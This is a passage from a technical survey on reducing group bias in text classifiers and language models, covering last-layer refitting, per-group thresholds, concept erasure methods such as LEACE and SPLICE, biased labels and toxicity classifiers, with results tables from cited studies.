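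Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments without any examples from the minority groups, and its worst-group accuracy was only 8.4%. Fitting a new head on balanced training data that included the omitted comments raised this to 66.5%, well above the 58.0% in the table. The representation could therefore support fairly good decisions about groups absent from fine-tuning, which is some of the best evidence that h can stay as it is.

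The gain on Civil Comments is weaker evidence about false alarms. About 11% of the training comments are toxic, compared with roughly half of the balanced set. By the formula for class weights, that difference alone adds about 2.1 to every score, equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.11. The ordinary classifier's worst group is almost certainly a group of toxic comments, many of which it misses, so a lower threshold would have raised accuracy on that group even with the old w. Average accuracy also fell by 4.9 points. Since 89% of comments are harmless, the overall false-positive rate must have risen by at least 5.5 points, unless recall fell. These results don't show that refitting narrows the false-positive gap at matched recall.

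MultiNLI is a cleaner test in this respect because its three labels are about equally common. The 8.8-point gain in the worst group therefore can't come from correcting for unequal label frequencies, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

### A new head or a threshold for each group

A year earlier, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, compared two ways of correcting a trained model. Classifier retraining freezes the representation h and fits a new head, for example after discarding part of the larger groups. Threshold correction keeps the old head and gives each group its own threshold, chosen on validation data. Their examples were photographs of birds, where the background is the shortcut, and of celebrities, where the shortcut links hair colour and gender.

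Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. Menon and colleagues also plotted the scores and found a consistent shift between subgroups, which is the level-shift pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that the score of a whole bird photograph was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a background adds the same amount whatever the bird, separate thresholds can cancel it without any loss in ranking.

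A refit can imitate those thresholds without the operator having to supply the group. As with weights by group and class, the head can subtract a constant from one group's scores by putting weight on whatever in h(x) reveals the group.

A refit can also reorder comments within a group, which separate thresholds cannot do. The worst-group accuracies above could reflect either effect. If subgroup AUC rose after the refit, that would show that the new head uses a better feature. If subgroup AUC stayed the same while BPSN AUC rose, that would suggest that the head had mostly learned to subtract a constant.

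A level shift therefore gives an operator little reason to refit if the operator knows each text's group and is allowed to use it. Refitting is more useful when the group is unknown at decision time, or when the old head ranks texts within the group badly.

### Newer tests on text

Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison favoured the refit in one respect, because the refit trained on validation data that the ordinary model used at most for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, then reported a "free lunch", in which holding back part of the training set and refitting the head on it could beat ordinary training on all the data, even when the held-out part contained few examples from the worst group.

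Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explains why last-layer retraining works, but they found no strong evidence of collapse in BERT on Civil Comments or MultiNLI, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. In neural collapse, training pulls the vectors of all examples with the same label towards a single point. Under their hypothesis, the largest groups would dominate that point, and a new head could learn more about the small groups from held-out examples, which do not collapse.

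They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary model on the held-out examples. The new head generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was less balanced. With the benchmarks' natural group ratios and no rebalancing, refitting never clearly beat ordinary training on any of the four datasets.

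So the free lunch came mostly from better-balanced data. Some of the earlier gains arose because a poor balancing method had weakened the comparison model. Automatic feature reweighting, a related method, uses no group labels but gives more weight to held-out examples that the first model gets wrong. Many of these come from small groups, so Hill and colleagues regard the method as another way to balance groups.

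Their results still favour refitting the last layer over retraining the whole network. On Civil Comments, refitting the last layer at a given group ratio gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. If the frozen representation had been limiting accuracy, retraining all of BERT's layers on better-balanced data should have helped more.

*Group Robustness under the Microscope* found that repeating or upweighting examples of the rarer class often makes worst-group accuracy collapse when the whole network trains on them. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit of the last layer could bring such a model up to about the level of the best class-balanced network.

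The exception was MultiNLI, where ordinary training on all the data, with its natural group ratios, beat every refit they tried. One plausible explanation is that the representation was still improving with more examples, so holding data back hurt accuracy more than a new head could make up for. This doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' gain on MultiNLI, because they balanced the groups explicitly. But equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell in the controlled experiment as the ratio approached 1.

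Hill and colleagues merged all identities in Civil Comments into one attribute, so their worst-group accuracy could hide a problem with comments about a particular religion. They also measured accuracy at a fixed decision rule. Their experiment is good evidence about where worst-group accuracy comes from, but they did not measure the false-positive gap at matched recall.

Label errors are a further risk, and Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) note that many last-layer methods are vulnerable to them. Methods that give more weight to misclassified examples are a clear case, because a wrongly labelled comment looks just like a hard one. The paper's correction works for a broad range of symmetric noise, in which errors are equally likely in either direction. But raters who mistake African American English for abuse err mostly in one direction, and a new head fitted to their labels will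 learn the same mistake.

### A representation can reveal the group and still give fair predictions

Many debiasing methods assume that if a classifier's representation h does not reveal the group (representational fairness), its predictions will have similar error rates across groups (empirical fairness). Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on two datasets in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*

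One dataset, Moji, contains tweets labelled happy or sad, with the author's dialect inferred as African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy and 80% of the Standard American English tweets are sad, so a classifier can learn to predict sentiment from dialect. The test data are balanced. The other dataset, Bios, contains online biographies of women and men in 28 professions.

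To measure leakage, Shen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the group from the classifier's last hidden vector. Leakage is this network's accuracy, which would be about 50% on Moji if it were guessing. To measure empirical fairness, they calculated the difference in recall between the two groups for each label, took the root mean square of these differences, and subtracted the result from 100.

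| Method | Moji, fairness | Moji, leakage | Bios, fairness | Bios, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| FairBatch (adjusts how often training samples each group) | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Gate (balanced training, with the group as an input) | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive loss (mixes the groups' vectors together) | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

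Gate uses the balanced training from *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) and also gives the network the group label. Its representation therefore leaks the group completely, yet Gate was among the fairest methods on both datasets and the most accurate of the eight methods. On Bios, the contrastive loss hid gender best, but its predictions were slightly less fair than those from ordinary training. Across methods, the correlation between representational and empirical fairness was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios.

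Those correlations are less precise than they look, because they rest on very few independent comparisons. Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five families and drew 20,000 simulated points from a distribution fitted to each. The individual counterexamples are more convincing. FairBatch is the most relevant one for an operator who doesn't know the group, because it reached a fairness of 90.6 on Moji without needing the group at decision time and without reducing leakage.

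Every method in the experiment, though, trained a small network on top of a fixed pretrained model that turned each text into a vector, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a linear refit. The findings therefore support leaving the language model alone more directly than they support changing only the last layer.

The result makes sense geometrically. A head can ignore a direction that reveals the group, as the direction (0, 1) does in the Gaussian example. Hiding the group can also conflict with equal error rates. If h contains no trace of the group, every head flags the same share of each group. That share equals

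π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate,

where π is the group's share of toxic comments. If π differs between groups while recall and the false-positive rate do not, the shares can be equal only when recall equals the false-positive rate, and then the flags carry no information.

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) concludes that another common measure can also be independent of how well a model performs for each group. This measure is the strength of the model's associations between groups and loaded words, such as slurs or prestigious job titles. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for all classifiers built on it and all populations they might be used on. An engineer therefore has to test the finished classifier on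 the population that will use it.

### When a new head is not enough

A refit fails if h lacks the useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could recover little about the photograph from what the networks had learned. Refitting also benefits from pretraining. On the bird photographs, a refit reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy with a pretrained network but only 53.9% with one trained from scratch on about 4,800 pictures.

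Language models have usually had extensive pretraining, and size seems to help. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger pretrained BERT models did better on the worst group of MultiNLI, even with ordinary training.

A refit can also fall short when the useful feature is present but points in nearly the same direction as the group. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, give a lower bound for this case. It uses these quantities:

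- w is the scoring direction, scaled to length 1.
- a is a unit vector in the direction that carries the task.
- b is a unit vector in the direction that separates the two groups' average representations.
- ℓ = a·b is the cosine of the angle between the task and group directions.
- ρ is the required alignment with the task, so w·a must be at least ρ.
- δ is the distance between the groups' average representations.
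- D(w) is the difference between the groups' average scores.

They first rescale h so that it varies equally in all directions, and assume that the groups' averages differ only along b. Then

D(w) ≥ δ · max(0, ρℓ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(1 − ℓ²)).

The formula can be read in terms of angles. With ℓ = 0.6, the task direction and the group direction b are 53° apart. If the required alignment is 0.95, w can turn at most 18° from the task direction. Turning it directly away from b puts it 71° from b, and the cosine of 71° is about 0.32, so at least 32% of the group separation remains in the scores. If the required alignment is only 0.8, w can turn 37°, which puts it at a right angle to b, and the bound is zero.

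To see what this costs, suppose that toxic and harmless comments are 2 standard deviations apart along a, and that scores are normally distributed within each class:

| Required alignment ρ | Smallest share of group separation left | AUC within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.87 |

Nearly half of the group separation can be removed with a loss of 0.01 in AUC, while removing the rest lowers AUC by another 0.04. The loss grows as the two directions converge. A head at right angles to b can keep at most √(1 − ℓ²) of the separation between toxic and harmless comments, which is 80% when ℓ = 0.6 but only 31% when ℓ = 0.95.

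The bound concerns average scores, not error rates, but the same geometry applies to harmless comments alone. If two groups' harmless comments are 1.5 standard deviations apart along b, a remaining share of 0.32 leaves their scores 0.48 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the lower-scoring group's harmless comments then flags about 21% of the other's. Separate thresholds could remove this gap if the groups' scores differ only by a constant. The bound therefore matters most to an operator who must apply one linear head and one threshold to everyone. It does not cover heads with extra layers.

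The geometry is general, but Shamsaie and Modarressi tested it only on audio. They combined 120 sentences, 24 synthetic voices and ten speaking styles into 28,800 recordings, and ran them through ten audio encoders. The largest cosine between directions that carry a sentence's content and directions that carry the voice ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. The average overlap between the two sets of directions correlated at 0.93 with the measured differences in average scores. Under their theory's assumptions, these two quantities are nearly proportional, so the correlation mostly confirms that the assumptions roughly hold for these encoders.

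They also trained a small adapter to reduce the overlap between the two sets of directions. In one encoder, it lowered the largest cosine from 0.62 to 0.31. By the formula above, a linear head that ignores the group direction could then keep 95% of the task separation, up from 78%.

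## The case for changing the representation

An adapter like Shamsaie and Modarressi's changes the representation h, so it affects every head built on h. A company may compute a text's representation once and then use it to detect abuse, sort biographies and rank job applications. Refitting one head corrects only one of these uses. If h still encodes gender or race, the head for the next task can learn to use that attribute again.

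Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAIRSPLIT* that training methods that act only on predictions give limited guarantees because they don't directly shape the representation. Their method sorts the entries of h into two sets during training. One set is meant to depend as little as possible on the attribute, and only that set reaches the head. For a linear head, they prove that the difference between any two groups' average scores is at most a constant times the square root of that set's remaining dependence on the attribute. The constant depends on the head's largest weight but not on what the head predicts, so the guarantee extends to new tasks. The guarantee covers only average scores, so false-positive rates can still differ.

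Leaving gender in the representation is most dangerous when a new task has biased labels. If recruiters have given women unfairly low scores, a classifier head trained on those scores will predict them more accurately if it uses gender to score women lower too. Encoding a protected attribute does no harm by itself. Shen and colleagues showed that classifiers could be fair even when the attribute could still be predicted from their representations. The case for changing the representation therefore depends on how later heads may use the attribute.

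### How to remove an attribute

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from h. The adversary minimizes its own loss, while the layers that compute h minimize

task loss − λ · adversary's loss,

where λ sets the importance of hiding the attribute. These layers only have to defeat the adversary they train against, and a classifier trained afterwards may find traces that it missed. According to Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, later work judged such methods unsuccessful at removing concepts, and many researchers turned to the easier goal of defeating every linear classifier.

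*Null It Out* (2020) pursues that goal with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from h.
2. Subtract from every h its component along the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier no longer works.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until the attribute is no longer predictable.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because several directions may each carry part of the information and, with a binary attribute, each round removes only one dimension. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, for word vectors, removing the single direction that joins the two groups' average vectors hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

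*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, requires the edited representation to have zero covariance with the attribute. For two groups, this means that their average vectors must be equal. Let δ be the difference between the averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of h. The edit is then

LEACE(h) = h − t(h)·δ, where t(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

t(h) is a linear estimate of group membership, scaled so that its averages for the two groups differ by 1. Of all linear edits that satisfy the condition, this edit changes h the least on average. Fitting the edit requires group labels, but applying it to new texts does not.

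Zero covariance guarantees that no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose 90% of the first group score 1 and the rest score −9, while everyone in the second group scores 0. Both averages are 0, but a member of the first group outranks a member of the second 90% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 90% of the first group and nobody in the second.

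A nonlinear head can also use differences in spread between groups. If one group's values are 1 or −1 equally often and the other's are always 0, LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the value reveals the group. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such nonlinear information by replacing INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and using the network's gradients to choose each edit.

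### Editing the vector or turning the head

For a fixed linear head, the choice between editing h and changing w is only a choice of description. Any linear edit is a matrix P, and

w·(Ph) = (Pᵀw)·h.

Applying the old head to the edited vector gives every text the same score as applying a head with the direction Pᵀw to the original vector. The operator could therefore leave the representation unchanged and store 768 new weights.

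With LEACE, the score becomes

w·LEACE(h) = w·h − (w·δ)·t(h).

Here w·δ is the difference between the groups' average scores. If this difference is 1.2 and half the comments mention an identity, erasure lowers the score by 0.6 for a typical comment that mentions one and raises it by 0.6 for a typical comment that doesn't. The scores of comments in between change less. Menon and Williamson's rule for demographic parity has a similar form, in which the threshold rises with the probability of group membership.

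Oracle LEACE is a variant for operators who know each text's group. It replaces t(h) with the group label (0 or 1) minus its average. For a fixed linear head, this lowers every group member's score by w·δ relative to everyone else's, which is the same as recalibrating each group by a constant. Oracle LEACE therefore helps with overlap no more than separate thresholds do.

If the head has extra layers, an engineer can still absorb P into the first layer's weights. But the result is no longer just a new scoring direction, and later layers can use any nonlinear information about the group that remains.

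### What changes after a refit

Usually the engineer erases the attribute and then fits a new linear head. By the same identity, a head w on the edited vectors is equivalent to a head v = Pᵀw on the original ones. If P removes only δ, v can be any vector orthogonal to δ. Refitting after LEACE therefore finds the best scoring direction that gives the groups equal average scores. An engineer with one task could impose that constraint directly on the head and leave h unchanged. Editing h is useful because the constraint then applies to every linear head later fitted to it.

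Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, linear heads refitted without a penalty make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. So although LEACE changes h as little as possible, a head refitted this way makes the same predictions after LEACE as after the simpler projection along the difference in averages. INLP may remove other directions, so it can give different results.

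The choice of edit matters if the refit penalizes the weights or if nobody refits the head. SPLICE, proposed for these cases, preserves the covariance between h and the task label. With a binary attribute, it still subtracts a multiple of δ but replaces t(h) with an estimate of group membership that is uncorrelated with the task. To remove gender from biographies, for instance, the estimate might rely on pronouns rather than on words that also indicate the occupation.

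One experiment compared SPLICE and LEACE, two methods of erasing gender from a model's representation. BERT was fine-tuned to recognize professors' biographies, using training sets in which gender and occupation were increasingly correlated. Gender was then erased, and the head was refitted with an L2 penalty. As the training correlation grew, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE, both overall and on the worst group, on test data where gender and occupation were uncorrelated. A theorem in the same paper rules out any difference between the methods without a penalty, so this advantage must come from how the penalty treats the differently edited vectors.

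In their experiments on Llama language models, the researchers did not refit the last layer. The models completed sentences about professions, and the researchers measured how stereotypes (as with "plumber") and factual gender (as with "waitress") influenced the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. After LEACE the factor was 0.85, and after SPLICE it was 0.79. For factual gender, the factor fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE, so SPLICE increased the model's reliance on factual gender instead of only preserving it.

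### Occupations and dialects

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, show how much harm erasure can do when the attribute and the task are closely linked. They used Moji, the tweets in two dialects, and a two-occupation version of Bios in which gender and occupation are strongly associated. They applied LEACE to the last hidden layer and left the final linear layer unchanged, so erasure here amounts to a new scoring direction. Their fairness score rises as the groups' recalls become more equal.

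| Method | Occupations, fairness | Occupations, accuracy | Moji, fairness | Moji, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.4 | 96.7 | 61.8 | 79.1 |
| Adversarial training | 97.2 | 94.8 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Balanced training | 95.8 | 95.2 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| LEACE on every text | 92.8 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| LEACE on selected texts | 94.5 | 92.0 | 75.7 | 72.7 |

Applying LEACE to every text cut accuracy on occupations from 96.7% to 60.5%. This is probably because most of the women in the data have one occupation and most of the men have the other, so the difference between the average woman's vector and the average man's is largely a difference between occupations. Removing that difference discards much of the information the head uses to predict occupation. Fairness also varied widely between the five training runs.

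Selective debiasing avoids most of this loss by keeping the original prediction unless erasure changes it a lot. Kuzmin and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/p̂), where p is the original probability of each label and p̂ the probability after erasure. With two labels, the divergence is 0.04 if a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.8, and 0.79 if it falls to 0.3. The method replaces predictions whose divergence exceeds a threshold chosen on validation data. On the occupation data, this brought accuracy back to 92.0% and slightly raised fairness.

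The method suits an operator who can't retrain the model. For anyone who can, the table gives little reason to erase gender, because balanced training did better on the occupation data in both columns and about as well on Moji. Adversarial training also did well on the occupation data, despite its poor record at hiding attributes. Kuzmin and colleagues did not test refitting the last layer on balanced data.

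### Language models that screen applicants

A chat model that answers "yes" or "no" to a job application has no classification head to refit. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models invented university and job applications whose names suggested the applicant's race. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. For each set of qualifications, Nguyen and Tan took the standard deviation of the answers across four races. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations. It ranges from 0 to 50, where 50 means that the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two.

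Prompting did not fix Gemma's bias. Asking it not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several other instructions made it reject every applicant.

Nguyen and Tan then searched the model's internal vectors for a "race subspace", a set of directions where copying one applicant's components to another had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For Gemma, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, a 500-dimensional subspace worked best. Replacing each applicant's components in this subspace with the average across races reduced the bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Deleting the components worked better in admissions, where the score fell to 2.60. In hiring, deleting them made Gemma reject every applicant, which gives a bias score of zero because every applicant gets the same decision.

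The subspace did not transfer reliably. The subspace from admissions reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but when applications were bulleted lists instead of running text, averaging lowered Gemma's acceptance rate by 37 percentage points. When applications stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace cut bias from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the model's entire vector did almost as well, at 5.05. With the second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

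In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) got much better generalization from a simpler edit. They tested real résumés on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. With a plain prompt that warned against bias, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. Adding a company's name, location and culture description brought bias back despite the warning. In Mistral Small 24B, the difference in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The bias favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, whereas Gemma 2B had disadvantaged Black applicants.

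For race and gender separately, they found the direction u that joins the two groups' average vectors in each layer, after adjusting for how much each entry varies. Their edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. It gives every applicant the same neutral value along u, at every layer and every word. In preliminary tests, setting the value to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

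The edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions with a separate set of artificial scenarios, so the result on real résumés tests whether those directions transfer. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 for the smallest model.

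Removing one direction per attribute may generalize better than removing a quarter of the dimensions, since a large subspace is bound to contain things other than race. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain. Neither study compared its edit with separate thresholds on the model's probability of answering "yes". The résumé results suggest a weakness of such thresholds, because an operator who had fitted them under the plain prompt would have corrected a gap of 2 points when the real gap was 11. Both studies measured only whether a decision depends on signs of race or gender. They had no record of who was qualified, so they can't show how the edits affected error rates.

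### When the labels are biased

Every method discussed so far treats the labels as correct. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied the effect of biased labels. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, which they varied up to 2.5 points. They trained linear models on the biased scores, using standard text embeddings of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts.

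To measure a model's bias, they used language models to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and averaged the difference between the predictions. They prove that a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its representation allows has the bias

b₀ + 2b·r.

Here b₀ is the bias of a model trained on the true scores, and r is how much the rewriting changes the probability, estimated from the representation, that the applicant is a man. This formula is the best theoretical argument for changing the representation, because if r is zero, the model inherits none of the injected bias. For the standard embeddings, r was 0.912 and b₀ was −0.67, so the predicted bias in favour of men is 1.15 points when b = 1 and 3.89 points when b = 2.5. The measured values matched these predictions almost perfectly. With b = 2.5, a policy of admitting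 the top 20% admitted almost no women.

Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Isley and colleagues had already calibrated the models against the biased scores with a linear function, and no increasing function changes who is in the top 20%. Calibrating men and women separately on the same labels would make the predictions reproduce the bias, because the labels of equally good men and women differ by 2b on average. Someone who knew b could subtract it from men's predictions and add it to women's, but in practice nobody can measure b without unbiased labels.

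Replacing names, pronouns and other gender cues in the text with neutral ones did not fully remove gender information from the embeddings either. A model could still predict gender from them with an AUC of 0.81.

Their solution is to build a new representation from permitted information. With the admissions staff, they defined 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendations, and had a language model score each application on them. Linear models trained on these features showed almost no bias at any value of b, and admitted the most women and the strongest applicants of any method tested. Adding the standard embeddings back made the models better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the true ones. An engineer who followed Cruz and Hardt's advice to start from the most accurate model would therefore have chosen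 the one with the embeddings if they measured accuracy against the biased scores, even though it predicted the true scores less well.

The test favoured the rubric, because the same admissions process produced the "true" scores and shaped the measures. Biased labels can also distort the weights of legitimate features. If women do more public service, a model trained on labels biased against women may give public service too little weight. The study supports choosing different features rather than erasing an attribute from the old ones. Isley and colleagues did not test erasure, on the theoretical grounds that a representation independent of gender forces the admitted class to have the same share of women as the applicant pool, even if the women are better qualified.

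### When hiding the group creates new gaps

This objection applies whenever groups differ in true base rates. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires the same distribution across groups only among texts with the same label, which implies equalized odds.

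Marginal invariance forces a classifier to make errors when toxicity rates differ between groups. Suppose 28% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic and 8% of the others are, and the classifier flags the same share q of both groups. Its error rate is at least the difference between q and 28% in the first group and between q and 8% in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

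The earlier example with two Gaussian features shows how erasure can reverse a bias when the groups' base rates differ. Ordinary harmless comments are centred on (0, 0), harmless comments that mention the identity on (1, 0), and toxic comments on (2, 2). Erasure removes the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. If toxic comments are equally common in both groups, that is the first feature, and the fair direction (0, 1) remains, with a false-positive rate of 23.6% in both groups at 90% recall. If instead 28% of comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments, the averages differ by (1.12, 0.40) and only the direction (−0.40, 1.12) remains. At the same recall, it wrongly flags 53% of ordinary harmless comments and 40% of those that mention the identity. Both rates are higher than with the fair direction, and the bias is now against ordinary comments.

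A representation with hundreds of dimensions leaves a refitted head more directions to use, so the damage would usually be smaller. Comparing the groups within a single class also avoids the error. Among harmless comments alone, the groups' averages differ by (1, 0), and removing that direction gives the fair head again. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws the same distinction between guarding an attribute globally and guarding it within each class of the task.

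Parikh and colleagues tested marginal invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, none of which involve text. They widened the base-rate differences by discarding half the positive examples from one group. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest marginal alignment of the representation, and the gap is the departure from equalized odds.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary | Gap, aligned | AUC, ordinary | AUC, aligned |
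|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Alignment widened the gap on four of the five tabular datasets. It narrowed the gap on both X-ray tasks, but group membership remained easier to detect after alignment on those tasks than on most of the tabular datasets. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from hiding demographic information partly because their methods did not hide it completely.

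On the Dutch census data, aligning the finished score instead of the representation gave nearly the same fairness results. The groups' rates of positive predictions were almost equal, and the equalized-odds gap was 0.26, compared with 0.31 with the aligned representation. AUC also fell less, to 0.81 rather than 0.71. For a single task, then, aligning all of h brought no extra fairness, as expected when every fairness criterion depends only on the score. The experiment had one task and one dataset, so it doesn't test whether an aligned representation would protect later heads.

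LEACE equalizes only averages, which may not be enough to close the equalized-odds gap. In a further experiment on the same data, Parikh and colleagues retrained the head with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores within each class. Strong penalties brought these differences to zero, but the equalized-odds gap rose from about 0.055 to 0.08 because the groups' scores were still distributed differently around the same averages.

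Marginal invariance is also fragile, because a representation aligned for one mix of texts loses its alignment if toxic comments about one group become more common, say after a news event. Class-conditional invariance survives such a change as long as the toxic comments and the harmless ones each stay the same in kind. But it relies on the labels to decide which texts to compare. If raters have marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, class-conditional alignment will match those tweets with abusive ones written in other dialects.

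## What the methods do to toxicity classifiers

Researchers have tried most of these remedies on toxicity classifiers, which tend to flag harmless comments about gay people, Muslims and race. In short test sentences, mentioning one of these subjects raises the scores of harmless and abusive sentences by roughly the same amount, which separate thresholds can correct. In real comments, especially those about race, much of the problem is that harmless and abusive comments get overlapping scores. The training methods tested so far mostly reduce false alarms but increase the amount of abuse missed.

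### Test sentences and real comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, the same share as in the test data, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so the word was a useful predictor of toxicity in the training data.

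To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, so that comments with each identity term were toxic about as often as other comments of the same length. They tested the result on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". For each identity term, they took the difference between its false-positive rate and the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages did not help, so the gain came from the identity terms, not the extra data.

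Adding harmless examples for one group resembles weighting by group and class, which lowers the group's scores by a constant if the model can represent the true probabilities. A constant reduction suits the errors Borkan and colleagues found when they tested an early version of Perspective, Google's public toxicity classifier, on template sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was only 0.43. The classifier could tell hateful sentences about gay people from friendly ones, but more than half the time it scored the friendly ones above hateful sentences about other groups. BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version trained with added harmless text.

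On real comments, by contrast, the early version's scores for toxic and harmless text almost completely overlapped among comments under 100 characters that mentioned homosexuality. The later version gave the harmless ones lower scores, but it did not improve on short comments about Black or Asian people, for whom the developers had added no harmless text. Each template sentence is plainly hateful or harmless, so templates make separate thresholds look more effective than they would be on a website.

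### Ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO

Surana compared three ways of training DistilBERT, using 200,000 comments from Civil Comments split into 160,000 for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. The first used the ordinary loss. The second weighted each comment in inverse proportion to the number of comments with the same identity and label, up to a weight of 50. The third used Group DRO. Overall AUC was 0.940 with the ordinary loss, 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with Group DRO.

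| Comments that mention | Test comments | Subgroup AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | BPSN AUC, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Jews | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 |
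| Women | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 |
| Men | 506 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 |

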